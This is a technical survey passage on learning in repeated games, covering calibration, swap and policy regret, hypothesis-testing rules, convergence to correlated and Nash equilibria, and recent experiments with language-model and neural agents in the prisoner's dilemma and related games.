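If both players best respond to forecasts that are right on average, their play approaches the correlated equilibria of the one-round game. If they also share the same forecast, their play comes close to Nash equilibrium. But such forecasts don't lead to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the guarantees hold the other player's moves fixed and leave out how he would have reacted if the first player had moved differently. Newer benchmarks include these reactions, but the learners that meet them rely on strong assumptions about the other player.

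### What calibration promises

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a probability of 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Take the game of chicken again, where swerving earns a driver 6 if the other swerves and 2 if not, while staying on course earns 7 or 0. If Bob swerves with probability p, Alice expects 2 + 4p from swerving and 7p from staying, so she should stay only if p is above 2/3. Here is a calibrated record of 400 rounds:

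| Alice's forecast that Bob swerves | Rounds | Rounds in which Bob swerved | Alice's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | swerve |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | swerve |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | stay |

Alice's calibration error after T rounds is the weighted average gap between each forecast p and the true frequency in the rounds where she made that forecast. Each gap's weight is the share of all T rounds with that forecast. She is calibrated if the error goes to zero as T grows. In the table it is exactly zero.

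Such a record gives incomplete knowledge of Bob because it shows how often he swerves in each group of rounds, but not in which rounds or why. He might be tossing coins, following a timetable or running an enormous calculation.

### From calibration to correlated equilibrium

Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that if both players best respond to calibrated forecasts, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. The players consider only the current round, and neither needs to know the other's payoffs. In the example, the proof goes like this:

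1. **Average the forecasts.** Over the 300 rounds in which Alice swerves, her forecasts average 50 percent. Expected payoffs are linear in p, so an action that is a best response to several forecasts is also a best response to their average. Swerving is therefore best against 50 percent.
2. **Replace the forecasts with facts.** Because Alice is calibrated, the average forecast matches what Bob did. He swerved in 150 of these 300 rounds.
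3. **Compare the actions.** Swerving earned Alice 4 a round on average in these rounds, and staying would have earned her 3.5. In the 100 rounds in which she stayed, she earned 6.3, and swerving would have earned her 5.6.

So Alice couldn't have gained by replacing either action with the other every time she took it. If the same is true for Bob, the joint frequencies of their actions are a correlated equilibrium.

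The theorem requires the players to break ties by a fixed rule. Suppose each player in matching pennies forecasts a 50 percent chance of heads from the other in every round. Both are then indifferent, so they might both show heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Their forecasts are calibrated, but Alice, who wins when the pennies match, wins every round. Bob's forecast is correct on average over all rounds, but it is wrong for the rounds in which he shows heads, because Alice always shows heads in those rounds too.

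Calibration doesn't require a grain of truth. No deterministic forecaster can be calibrated against every opponent, because Bob could swerve exactly when Alice's forecast of swerving is below 50 percent. But Foster and Vohra give an explicit procedure for choosing forecasts partly at random, and it is calibrated whatever Bob does, as long as he can't see the forecast before he moves. Alice doesn't have to assume that he is rational or that his behaviour is stable. (Kusum's predictor has a related property on every sequence, but it needs an oracle.)

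The converse also holds for almost every game, since Foster and Vohra showed that each correlated equilibrium can be reached by some pair of calibrated forecasters. In chicken, the drivers could go through the three crash-free combinations in a fixed cycle. Each driver forecasts a 50 percent chance that the other will swerve before the two rounds in which they themselves will swerve, and a 100 percent chance before the round in which they will stay. Both drivers are calibrated and play best responses to their forecasts, and each averages 5 a round. This pattern of play isn't a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, so calibration alone can't guarantee one.

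Play doesn't have to converge either. Under replicator dynamics, a standard model of learning, actions that earn more than average become more common. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that in some small games, play averaged over time approaches correlated equilibrium at the fast rate of 1/T while the play itself remains chaotic.

### Why the groups can be larger

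Foster and Vohra's proof uses calibration only to show that the average forecast matches how often Bob swerved over all the rounds in which Alice took the same action. Suppose Bob had swerved in 50 of the 100 rounds with a forecast of 30 percent, and in 100 of the 200 rounds with a forecast of 60 percent. Both forecasts would be wrong, but the errors would cancel over the 300 rounds in which Alice swerved. She would still have nothing to gain by staying in those rounds.

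The corresponding benchmark is swap regret. It is the most a player could have gained, if the other's moves had stayed the same, by following a rule that replaces each action with another, such as "stay whenever I swerved". Ordinary regret considers only rules that replace every action with the same one. If each player's average swap regret is at most ε, the joint frequencies of their actions are an approximate correlated equilibrium, meaning that no replacement rule would have gained either player more than ε a round.

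*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a bound. For each of Alice's actions, her forecast errors are summed over the rounds in which she took it, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Her total swap regret is at most 2L times the sum of the sizes of these net errors across actions, where L measures how strongly her payoffs depend on what she forecasts. The factor of 2 arises because an error can distort her payoff estimates for both the action she took and the alternative.

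### A shared forecast and Nash equilibrium

In the cycle of crash-free combinations, the drivers need different expectations. When Alice swerves and Bob stays, she thinks he is equally likely to swerve or stay, while he is certain that she will swerve. Kakade and Foster showed in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* that if the players instead share one forecast, play comes close to Nash equilibrium.

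Kakade and Foster first needed a forecast that players can see before they move. A deterministic rule can't be calibrated in the ordinary sense, so they weakened the definition. Weak calibration gives each round a weight that changes gradually with the forecast, instead of sorting rounds into groups with sharp borders. Suppose Bob swerves whenever the forecast of swerving is below 50 percent, and the forecasts alternate between 49.9 and 50.1 percent. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but any gradual weighting gives the two forecasts almost the same weight, so their errors nearly cancel. Kakade and Foster constructed a deterministic rule that is weakly calibrated on every sequence.

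In each round, their process works as follows:

1. The rule computes a forecast of everyone's joint action from the record of play.
2. Each player privately rounds the forecast at random to a nearby one. For example, 0.8606 becomes 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. The rounding moves the forecast by at most ε.
3. Each player plays a best response to the rounded forecast and breaks ties by a fixed rule.

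If payoffs are between 0 and 1, the joint frequencies approach a weighted average of 2ε-Nash equilibria. The forecasts are also close to some 2ε-Nash equilibrium in nearly every round, though players may switch between equilibria infinitely often.

The proof relies on the fact that only the private rounding is random once the forecast is public, so the players act independently and each forecast f leads to a definite distribution of play, π(f). Weak calibration forces f and π(f) to agree for forecasts that the rule uses often. When they agree, every action a player takes is a best response to some distribution within ε of π(f), so its payoff is at most 2ε below the best possible. Because the players act independently, these near-best responses form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

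Both players can do worse when they have the same forecast than when their forecasts differ. The Nash equilibria of chicken give the drivers payoffs of 2 and 7, 7 and 2, or about 4.67 each. No weighted average of these gives both drivers more than about 4.67, while the cycle with different forecasts gave each of them 5.

The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, and a player who uses the forecast is protected even if the others ignore it. But the Nash result requires all of them to use the same rule, see the same complete record and randomize independently. This is much less demanding than sharing a reflective oracle, because a program can compute the rule. Still, agents from different designers might use different rules. If Alice and Bob each used their own, they would still reach approximate correlated equilibria by Foster and Vohra's theorem, but this proof would no longer guarantee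 Nash equilibria.

Foster and Young's impossibility theorem assumes that players optimize exactly, so it doesn't rule out the Nash result. In that result, the random rounding makes players' choices slightly suboptimal, which lets them randomize without being exactly indifferent. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) develops a version without the rounding, in which players' approximate best responses change continuously with deterministic forecasts.

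### What the forecasts cost

Kakade and Foster's process can take a very long time to converge, since the constants in its rate grow exponentially with the number of players and actions. Full calibration has a similar problem because it needs a group for every possible forecast. If Bob has ten actions, there are 92,378 forecasts in which every probability is a multiple of 10 percent. But if Alice also has ten actions, she needs only ten groups to keep her swap regret low.

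Noarov and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that works for any list of groups the forecaster chooses. It keeps a running total of the errors for each group, forecast quantity and direction (too high or too low), and gives more weight to the larger totals. It then chooses a forecast, at random if necessary, for which the expected weighted error is close to zero whatever happens next. Such a choice exists for much the same reason that some forecast in Kosoy's markets leaves the pooled traders unable to gain.

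For a group of n rounds, the total error is at most about √n, apart from logarithmic factors. If Alice has K actions, her average swap regret over T rounds is therefore at most about √(K/T). The computing time per round is polynomial in the number of groups and forecast quantities. Alice can also add groups that depend on the history, such as "rounds right after Alice defected". Many players with different payoffs can use the same forecast.

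The number of actions becomes a serious problem if each action is a plan for a whole game with several moves. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, review the known bounds and add a new one. This table gives the number of rounds needed for an average swap regret of ε, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors:

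| Setting | Rounds |
|---|---|
| n actions, method of Blum and Mansour (2007) | n/ε² |
| n actions, newer methods | (log n)^(1/ε) |
| Some games with several moves, any method | exponential in the smaller of d^(1/14) and ε^(−1/6) |

Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play ten-round episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Alice has about 10³⁰⁸ deterministic policies. For an ε of 0.1, the first method needs more than 10³⁰⁸ episodes and the second about 10²⁸. For ordinary regret, tens of thousands of episodes are enough, ignoring constants, because it grows like √(T log n) over T episodes with n policies, according to *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025).

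The last row is the new result of Anagnostides and colleagues, where d is the number of end points in the player's decision tree. It holds even for learners with unlimited computing power. But its exponents are so small that even with 10¹⁴ end points, d^(1/14) is only 10. The bound is therefore more a limit on what theorists can prove than an estimate of how long real learners will take.

Methods of finding a correlated equilibrium other than minimizing swap regret also face obstacles. Anagnostides and colleagues studied two-player games in which a strategy is a point in a d-dimensional cube. They proved that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium that mixes only polynomially many pairs of strategies is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The question is still open for games with several moves.

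Players can achieve lower regret with a narrower benchmark or a simpler set of actions. If a player considers only linear rules for replacing her strategies, she can achieve regret of about d√T, which *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) proves is the best possible rate. If an action is a single number and losses are convex, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) lowers the full swap regret from about T^(2/3) to about √T.

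### The opponent's reactions

All these benchmarks hold Bob's moves fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns Alice one more than cooperating against the same move, so her regret, ordinary or swap, is the number of rounds in which she cooperated. To keep it low, she has to defect in almost every round.

Better forecasts don't help. If Bob plays tit for tat, Alice can learn to predict his every move, but her best response in each single round is still to defect. Here are two ways she could play 100 rounds against him:

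| Alice's play | Her total payoff | Regret with Bob's moves fixed | Regret with Bob's reactions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| always defects | 102 | 0 | 99 |
| always cooperates | 200 | 100 | 1 |

The last column compares her with the best policy against tit for tat, which cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, for a total of 201. The benchmark with fixed moves therefore ranks the two strategies in the wrong order.

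### Regret that counts reactions

Policy regret compares what a player earned with what she would have earned if she had followed a different policy from the start and the others had reacted to it. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work in 2002 and 2012 on environments that remember only a player's last few actions. Arora and colleagues brought it to repeated games in 2018, but they compared the player's earnings only with what she would have earned by playing the same action every round. They also assumed that her opponents hardly respond to recent moves, which excludes tit for tat because it responds only to recent moves.

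Liu and colleagues propose a stronger benchmark, "repeated policy regret". It holds Bob's strategy (his rule for responding to every history) fixed, but lets his moves change when Alice's do. Alice's alternatives are also rules that respond to history, and these rules may change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this standard.

No learner can achieve low repeated policy regret in general. Liu and colleagues prove that three restrictions are necessary:

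- **The alternative policy must change slowly.** Suppose Alice guesses the side of a coin, and Bob always shows the side she is less likely to guess. She is wrong at least half the time, but a policy that may change freely every round could have guessed every side correctly.
- **The alternative policy must have imperfect memory.** Otherwise, a single unchanging policy could count the rounds and look up the right guess for each one.
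- **Bob must have imperfect memory.** Otherwise, he can set a trap in which Alice's first move decides whether he cooperates or defects forever, and she can't know in advance which move is the right one.

Limiting how many rounds Bob remembers isn't enough to prevent the trap, because he can preserve the result by copying his own last move. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of the past fades exponentially. Given the last k rounds, earlier events can change the probability of any action only by a factor no further from 1 than 1 − γ^(k+1) is, for some constant γ below 1.

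One of their algorithms uses a local version of regret that considers changing Alice's strategy in one round at a time. For two players with two actions each, its average regret is at most about 4^(m+1)·√(P/T) + (5γ)^(m+1), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. m is the number of past rounds the learner takes into account, and P limits how much the alternative policy may change. With γ = 1/8, bringing each term below 0.1 takes m = 4 and about 100 million × P rounds.

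The theorem requires γ to be at most 1/8 for two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that nothing in the history can change Bob's probability of cooperating by more than about seven percentage points, whereas tit for tat changes it from 1 to 0. Alice loses one point now by cooperating and gains less than 0.2 points later from such a weak reaction. Her best policy against any Bob the theorem covers is therefore to always defect.

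Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions. It requires all players to have a fixed, limited memory and to choose every action with at least some minimum probability. For example, Bob can play tit for tat but make the opposite move 5 percent of the time, in which case Alice does better by cooperating. The algorithm brings Alice's average regret down to ε after about Δ/ε⁴ rounds, up to factors that depend on the game. Here Δ is the total amount by which the other players' strategies and the alternative policy change over time. The result is useful only if Δ grows more slowly than T, so Bob's way of responding must gradually stabilize, which is a real restriction if he is learning too.

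The algorithms also use Bob's full strategy after each round, including how he would have responded to histories that never occurred. In a normal game, Alice sees only his move. Liu and colleagues cite earlier impossibility results for learners who don't see the opponent's full strategy.

If all players achieve low repeated policy regret over a long stretch and then repeat the strategies from that stretch in a loop, then under the paper's conditions they are in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game after every possible history, as long as they consider only deviations that change slowly enough. Liu and colleagues also tested the local version of this regret in the stag hunt, where two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0.1 and the other gets 0.8. In 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, they found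 that minimizing local regret can lead players to the better equilibrium.

### Too little data for long plans

In 2017 Kosoy gave a different reason for preferring incomplete models. She acknowledged that some learning methods have guarantees in environments more complex than the learner, but argued that these methods have too little training data to support long-term planning. For example, if Alice judges a 1,000-round plan only by its results, a million rounds give her only 1,000 results to learn from.

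A Bayesian agent can learn about long plans from single rounds, because each move tests hypotheses that also make predictions about the distant future. Its forecasts improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how far ahead it plans, but only if its prior allows for the truth. Kosoy wanted incomplete models to keep this advantage. For example, Alice can test the model "if Alice cooperated last round, Bob cooperates now" in every round after she cooperates. If the model holds up, she can use it to plan for a thousand rounds without having tried a plan that long.

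Liu and colleagues assume that the distant past hardly matters, so their algorithms can evaluate a policy from a short window of recent rounds despite the shortage of data. The resources the algorithms need grow exponentially with the length of the window. A window of 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma has about 10⁶⁰ possible histories, while Alice's one-in-a-hundred model of Bob needs only 101 states.

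## Do agents that test and discard simple models reach Nash equilibrium?

Agents come close to Nash equilibrium, and stay close most of the time, if each keeps one simple model of the other, tests it against recent play and replaces it at random when it fails. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved this in 2003. The agents don't need a grain of truth or knowledge of each other's payoffs. But they find the equilibrium by random search, which can take an extremely long time. Two studies from 2026 report cooperation or equilibrium-like play between AI agents that infer each other's strategies, but neither shows that the agents hold incomplete models.

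### One model at a time

Young (2016), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, describes the simplest version of the rule, in which a model gives each of the opponent's actions a fixed probability. Alice proceeds as follows:

1. She picks a model of Bob at random, with all models equally likely.
2. She plays a smoothed best response to it. She nearly always takes her best action if it is clearly better than the others, and she randomizes more evenly if the actions are close in value.
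3. In each round, she starts a test with probability 1/s, where s is a large number.
4. The test lasts s rounds. If the frequencies of Bob's actions differ from the model by more than a tolerance τ, she goes back to step 1. Otherwise she keeps the model.

Bob does the same. In the full version, a model may also let Bob's probabilities depend on the last few rounds.

Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies, which Alice wins if the sides match. Let each player's log odds for heads over tails be ten times the difference in expected payoff. If Alice models Bob as showing heads 60 percent of the time, she shows heads 98 percent of the time. If Bob models Alice as showing heads 30 percent of the time, he shows heads almost always. Both models are badly wrong, so both soon fail their tests.

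With a tolerance of 0.05, both models can pass only if each is within about half a percentage point of 50 percent. About one random pair in 10,000 meets this condition. Each player then shows heads between 44 and 56 percent of the time, and neither could gain more than about 0.12 a round by changing strategy.

### Near equilibrium, but not forever

A good model can fail a test by bad luck, just as a fair coin can give lopsided results, so players near equilibrium may not stay there. But by the theorem, for any game and any ε > 0, if s is large enough and τ small enough, the players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of all rounds.

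This works because the players' search time grows only in proportion to s, while the time a good pair of models survives grows exponentially with s. In the example, with s = 1,000, the search takes very roughly 15 million rounds. A fair coin fails about one test in 700, so even the best pair of models lasts less than a million rounds, and the players spend most of their time searching. With s = 10,000, the search takes about 150 million rounds, but the best pair then lasts more than 10²⁶ rounds.

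If the players slowly raise s and lower τ, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria, which means the chance that they are far from equilibrium in a given round shrinks to zero.

### How the rule avoids the impossibility results

Without smoothing, players in matching pennies would eventually discard any pair of models. A randomly drawn model almost never leaves a player exactly indifferent, so neither player would randomize, and then at least one must be badly wrong about the other. Foster and Young's 2001 impossibility theorem depends on this exact optimization and also assumes that players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Young considers the uncertainty about payoffs the more realistic assumption, and the testing rule keeps it.

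Random replacement prevents the players from reacting to each other in a fixed cycle. Each draw has some chance of landing in any region of possible models, including the small region around an equilibrium.

It also matters that Alice doesn't try to learn Bob's whole strategy. Bob tests models of Alice and occasionally switches, which a model of him as a coin with fixed odds can't capture. But her model only has to be accurate for the long stretches between his switches. Nachbar's impossibility theorem requires each player's list of strategies to contain near-best responses to his own beliefs, whereas here neither player's full strategy is on either player's list.

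Each model is complete, since it gives every action a definite probability. But the test accepts any behaviour with roughly the right frequencies, so passing it only supports an incomplete model, such as "over these s rounds, Bob shows heads between 45 and 55 percent of the time". As with calibration, Bob would also pass if he strictly alternated between heads and tails.

To notice such a pattern, Alice needs models with memory, which make random search much slower. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that remembers one round must cover four situations. If a guess has to be within 0.1 of the truth in each situation, about one random pair of models in 390,000 is good enough. A model that remembers two rounds must cover 16 situations, and only about one pair in 2 × 10²² is good enough.

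Players also need memory to cooperate, because defection is the best response to any memoryless model. The theorem doesn't determine which of the repeated game's many equilibria players with memory will find. *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) lets players also drop models that pass their tests, but less often when the players' payoffs are high. It proves that play converges to a selected subset of the one-round game's approximate Nash equilibria.

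### Testing without any model

The same search works for players who have no model of each other. In the regret-testing rule that Foster and Young published in 2006, Alice picks a randomized action, such as "heads with probability 0.37", and plays it for s rounds. She then works out how much more each single action would have earned. If the largest gain exceeds τ, she picks a new randomized action at random. Otherwise she keeps the old one. If both players follow this rule with suitable settings, they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time in any two-player game.

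Both rules converge because the players try things at random until neither has a reason to change, so the models aren't what makes hypothesis testing converge. A model can only make convergence faster, and to do that it has to guide the search, which a randomly drawn model doesn't do.

### Priors for players who optimize smoothly

*Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality* (Noguchi, 2006) builds the idea of random search and testing into Bayesian priors. Players with these priors play smoothed best responses for the whole repeated game. For any ε and any upper bound below 1 on the players' discount factors, there are priors with which the players almost surely reach an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game and stay in one from then on. The same priors work for all payoffs if the smoothing is slight enough.

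The construction uses "conditioning rules", which sort all histories into finitely many classes, such as "Bob cooperated last round" and "Bob defected last round". A rule holds for Bob if the probabilities of his actions are nearly the same after every history in a class. The rule doesn't specify those probabilities, so it resembles an incomplete model, although the finished prior gives definite forecasts.

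Noguchi points out that Nachbar's impossibility theorem, unlike Foster and Young's, still holds under smoothing. But it requires that Alice can predict Bob under many strategies of her own, including ones she never uses. Noguchi's players only have to predict what happens under the strategies they actually follow.

However, the theorems require the two priors to be compatible: for every conditioning rule on Bob's list, Alice's list must contain one that draws distinctions at least as fine, and vice versa. Two designers who never consulted each other might not meet this condition. The theorems also set no limit on how much computation the priors require.

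Alessandro Panella and Piotr Gmytrasiewicz took a more practical approach in 2017. Their agent models others as finite-state machines with randomized actions. It maintains a probability distribution over machines of every size, rather than keeping one model until it fails, so its models can grow with the complexity of the behaviour it sees. Updating this distribution exactly is too hard, so the agent approximates it by random sampling. In one of their simulated environments, two such agents learned to coordinate while learning about each other. This is evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't prove that such agents reach equilibrium.

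### What players lose by not knowing each other's payoffs

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if it doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs. In 2006 they proved that no uncoupled rule that uses only the last s rounds can make behaviour converge almost surely to Nash equilibrium in every game, however large s is. The same is true for ε-Nash equilibrium if ε is small.

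In matching pennies, for example, both players randomize at equilibrium, so every possible sequence of s rounds keeps coming up by chance. To stay at equilibrium, Alice must therefore play heads with probability 1/2 after every such sequence. Now suppose Bob's payoff for showing tails against heads rises from 1 to 3. Alice's equilibrium probability of heads falls to 1/3, which makes Bob indifferent between heads and tails. But her own payoffs haven't changed, so her rule still has her play heads half the time after every sequence.

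Hypothesis testing is also uncoupled, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because Alice remembers her current model as well as the last s rounds. She drew that model at random at some earlier time, so those rounds don't determine it. Young takes this as an example of how small the difference is between possible and impossible learning.

### How fast any rule could be

Better learning rules could be faster than blind search in many games, but probably not in all. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended this to games with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one in every case. If bounded agents whose learning rule is quick to compute always reached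 equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds, a computer could solve all these problems in polynomial time by simulating the agents. The hardness result also covers approximate equilibria if ε has to shrink as the game grows.

Players who don't know each other's payoffs would face the delay even with unlimited computing power, because they have to convey the missing information through their moves. Hart and Yishay Mansour showed in 2010 that when n players have two actions each, the number of rounds needed to reach an exact Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with n. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein extended this result to approximate Nash equilibria in 2017. Correlated equilibria take only polynomially many rounds.

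These are worst cases for one-round games with many actions or players. They are not an obstacle in games as small as the prisoner's dilemma, or in two-player zero-sum games, whose equilibria are easy to compute. Michael Littman and Peter Stone also found a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium, supported by threats of punishment, between two patient players of a repeated game. But the method requires knowing both players' payoffs, and later work showed that the problem is hard with three or more players. So for bounded agents who know only their own payoffs, a fast general guarantee is realistic for correlated equilibrium, but fast convergence to Nash equilibrium requires games with special structure or agents with special knowledge.

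### Language models that sample their beliefs

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that language models can approach Nash equilibrium without special training. A language model normally samples its answers, so Kang studies an agent that draws one strategy for Bob from its current beliefs and plays a best response to it, as in Thompson sampling.

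Acting on a single sample costs the agent something as long as it is uncertain. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent samples would differ. If Alice gives 90 percent to tit for tat and 10 percent to grim trigger, this is 0.18. The loss disappears if her beliefs settle on one strategy, which Kang proves under these assumptions:

- Alice considers a finite list of strategies that includes Bob's real one.
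- After every history, each strategy on the list gives every action at least some fixed minimum probability.
- Along the actual course of play, each wrong strategy keeps making forecasts that differ measurably from the true probabilities.

If this is true for all players, then with probability 1 their play eventually comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays there. The theorem does not cover games such as matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, which Norman had identified as the difficult ones.

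The first assumption is the grain of truth again. If Bob also samples and plans, his real strategy includes that sampling and planning, and Alice's list has to contain that whole strategy. Kang assumes such lists exist instead of constructing them. The lists in the experiments contain eight simple strategies per player, and the agents' own method isn't among them. Some of the listed strategies, such as "always cooperate", also give certain actions zero probability, so the experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions.

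Kang had two copies of the model Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in 200-round matches, 20 per setting. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, battle of the sexes and three small economic games. In the promotion game, two firms choose between regular prices, discounts and a price war. In the Samaritan game, a helper faces a recipient who may shirk, and in the lemons game, a seller may offer low quality.

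The model played in three ways. It chose an action directly, it predicted the other player's next move and then chose, or it picked a strategy label for the other player from the list, after which ordinary code planned a response by looking 20 rounds ahead. The table shows the percentage of rounds 161 to 180 in which the players' moves matched an equilibrium:

| Game | Any equilibrium: direct | Any: predict | Any: sample and plan | Specified equilibrium: predict | Specified: sample and plan |
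|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60 | 100 | 87.8 | 100 | 98 |
| Promotion | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 94.8 |
| Samaritan | 64.5 | 100 | 97.2 | 0 | 93.3 |
| Lemons | 0 | 100 | 89.8 | 0 | 93.5 |

For the last two columns, the prompt specified a cooperative equilibrium and told each player to strongly expect the other to follow it. Direct choice scored zero in all five games on this test. When the players had to learn their payoffs from noisy rewards, the planning agents still followed the specified equilibrium in 71 to 98 percent of the rounds, and the other two methods scored 5 percent or less.

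The first three columns are weaker evidence than they look. In the prisoner's dilemma, both joint cooperation and joint defection count as matches, so two players tossing coins would score 50 percent. They would also score 50 percent in battle of the sexes. The scores also don't measure how the agents would respond to a deviation, and cooperation is an equilibrium only because of the threat of punishment. The last column shows that planning agents can follow an equilibrium that someone has described to them, which is easier than finding one.

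The score of 100 for prediction in the specified prisoner's dilemma is odd. Kang attributes it to optimistic beliefs, but an agent that expected cooperation would still earn more by defecting (5) than by cooperating (3). An agent that predicted the next move and best responded to it would defect whatever it predicted. The language model evidently wasn't following the rule in Kang's theorem about one-step prediction.

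The planning agents don't use incomplete models, because every label on the list stands for a complete strategy, such as grim trigger or "cooperate with probability 0.9". The experiments don't show whether the language model's beliefs are vaguer than the label it picks.

### Agents trained against many opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple opponent with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.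 The agents had to work out from the moves whom they were facing.

One training method taught the network only which actions were rewarded. The other taught it to predict the whole course of the game, including its own moves, and the agent simulated 15 rounds ahead to improve its choices. Agents of both types learned to cooperate with each other.

The agents learned to defect rather than cooperate if they trained only against other learners. They also learned to defect if they were told at the start whether they faced a learner or which probabilities a simple opponent used. So cooperation depended on having to infer the opponent's strategy during play.

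Weis and colleagues traced the cause in stages, beginning with the predictive agents:

1. An agent trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one and adapt to it within a game.
2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, rewarding the frozen agent just enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share of the payoff.
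3. Two extorting agents then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

The last stage was less reliable for the agents that learned only from payoffs. They moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting.

Full cooperation can't be an exact Nash equilibrium here, because the game has a fixed last round in which an agent can gain a point by defecting without being punished. That gain averages only 0.01 points per round over 100 rounds, so cooperation could still be part of an ε-Nash equilibrium with a small ε. Establishing this would require measuring how much a newly trained opponent could gain against the final agents.

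The paper's theory guarantees less than Nash equilibrium. Weis and colleagues prove that if the predictive agents converge and predict the actual play perfectly, their behaviour is consistent with a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best according to its own model, which may be wrong about moves the agent never makes.

These agents don't hold incomplete models either. The predictive network assigns a definite probability to each possible next move, and the other type of network has no explicit model of its opponent. The proof uses something like worst-case reasoning, since it assigns untried actions the lowest possible payoff. But this only shows that some set of beliefs would justify the agents' behaviour, and the trained networks may predict something different.

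## Do agents that try the most hopeful models first end up cooperating?

Two agents that each follow their most hopeful surviving model of the other may well end up cooperating in many two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, but no one has proved it. Each agent starts with high demands and lowers them as the other's moves refute its models. *infra bayesian haggling*, a 2024 post that develops an idea of Kosoy's, proves that such an agent earns at least the value of any true model on its list, but gives only an informal argument about what happens when two of these agents meet. The same argument predicts some bad outcomes with three players.

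### The haggling rule

Alice starts with a finite list of models of Bob and a prior over them. She then does the following:

1. She discards every model that Bob's moves have refuted.
2. Among the rest, she finds the models with the highest value.
3. If several are tied, she draws one at random according to her prior.
4. She works out the best policy for the worst case under that model.
5. She follows this policy until Bob makes a move that the model rules out. Then she goes back to step 1.

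Foster and Young's testing rule also replaces failed models at random, but it draws from all models instead of only the most promising ones.

The models are the finite-state ones described earlier, which limit Bob's possible moves in each state without assigning them probabilities. The list always includes the empty model, which allows Bob any move, so Alice never runs out of models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the empty model's value is 1, and its best policy is to defect forever.

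A single unexpected move refutes a model that has no probabilities. Suppose Bob plays tit for tat but makes the opposite move by accident in 5 percent of rounds. His accidents eventually refute every model in which Alice could earn more than 1 a round, and she ends up defecting forever. She then earns about 1.1 a round, when she could have earned about 1.9 by always cooperating. The post leaves models with probabilities to future work, since they would need a statistical test to decide when a model has failed.

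The models must also be resettable, meaning that Alice can always get back to the starting state. Tit for tat is resettable because Bob cooperates again after Alice cooperates for one round. Grim trigger is not resettable, and an agent that tests its most hopeful models first would set off Bob's permanent defection almost at once by trying to exploit him.

### What the proof covers

The main theorem, Proposition 1, is the payoff floor described earlier, which holds as γ approaches 1. The proof limits how many rounds can go badly while she follows false models:

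- **She never settles for less than the true model's value.** The true model stays on her list, so any model she follows instead has at least the same value.
- **Play under a false model goes in loops.** Until Bob refutes the model, he makes only moves that it allows. The model has at most N states, so Alice soon returns to a state she has visited before.
- **Loops pay enough.** Bob could repeat the same loop forever without refuting the model. The model's value is her payoff in the worst case, so her average over the loop can't be much lower. (Resettability is needed here, because she may enter the model in a bad state and have to work her way back.)
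- **Few rounds lie outside the loops.** There are at most about N of them for each model, however long the model survives.

Alice's shortfall is at most 3(1−γ)KN²R, where K is the number of models, N is the maximum number of states in a model, and R is the difference between the best and worst payoffs. For 100 models of up to ten states in the prisoner's dilemma, this is 90,000(1−γ). To bring it below 0.1, she has to be patient enough to care about the next 900,000 rounds or so.

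The theorem guarantees much less when Bob is haggling too. He changes his policy whenever one of his own models fails, so the empty model may be the only one on Alice's list that he satisfies from start to finish. In that case she is guaranteed only 1 per round, the same as if both defected forever.

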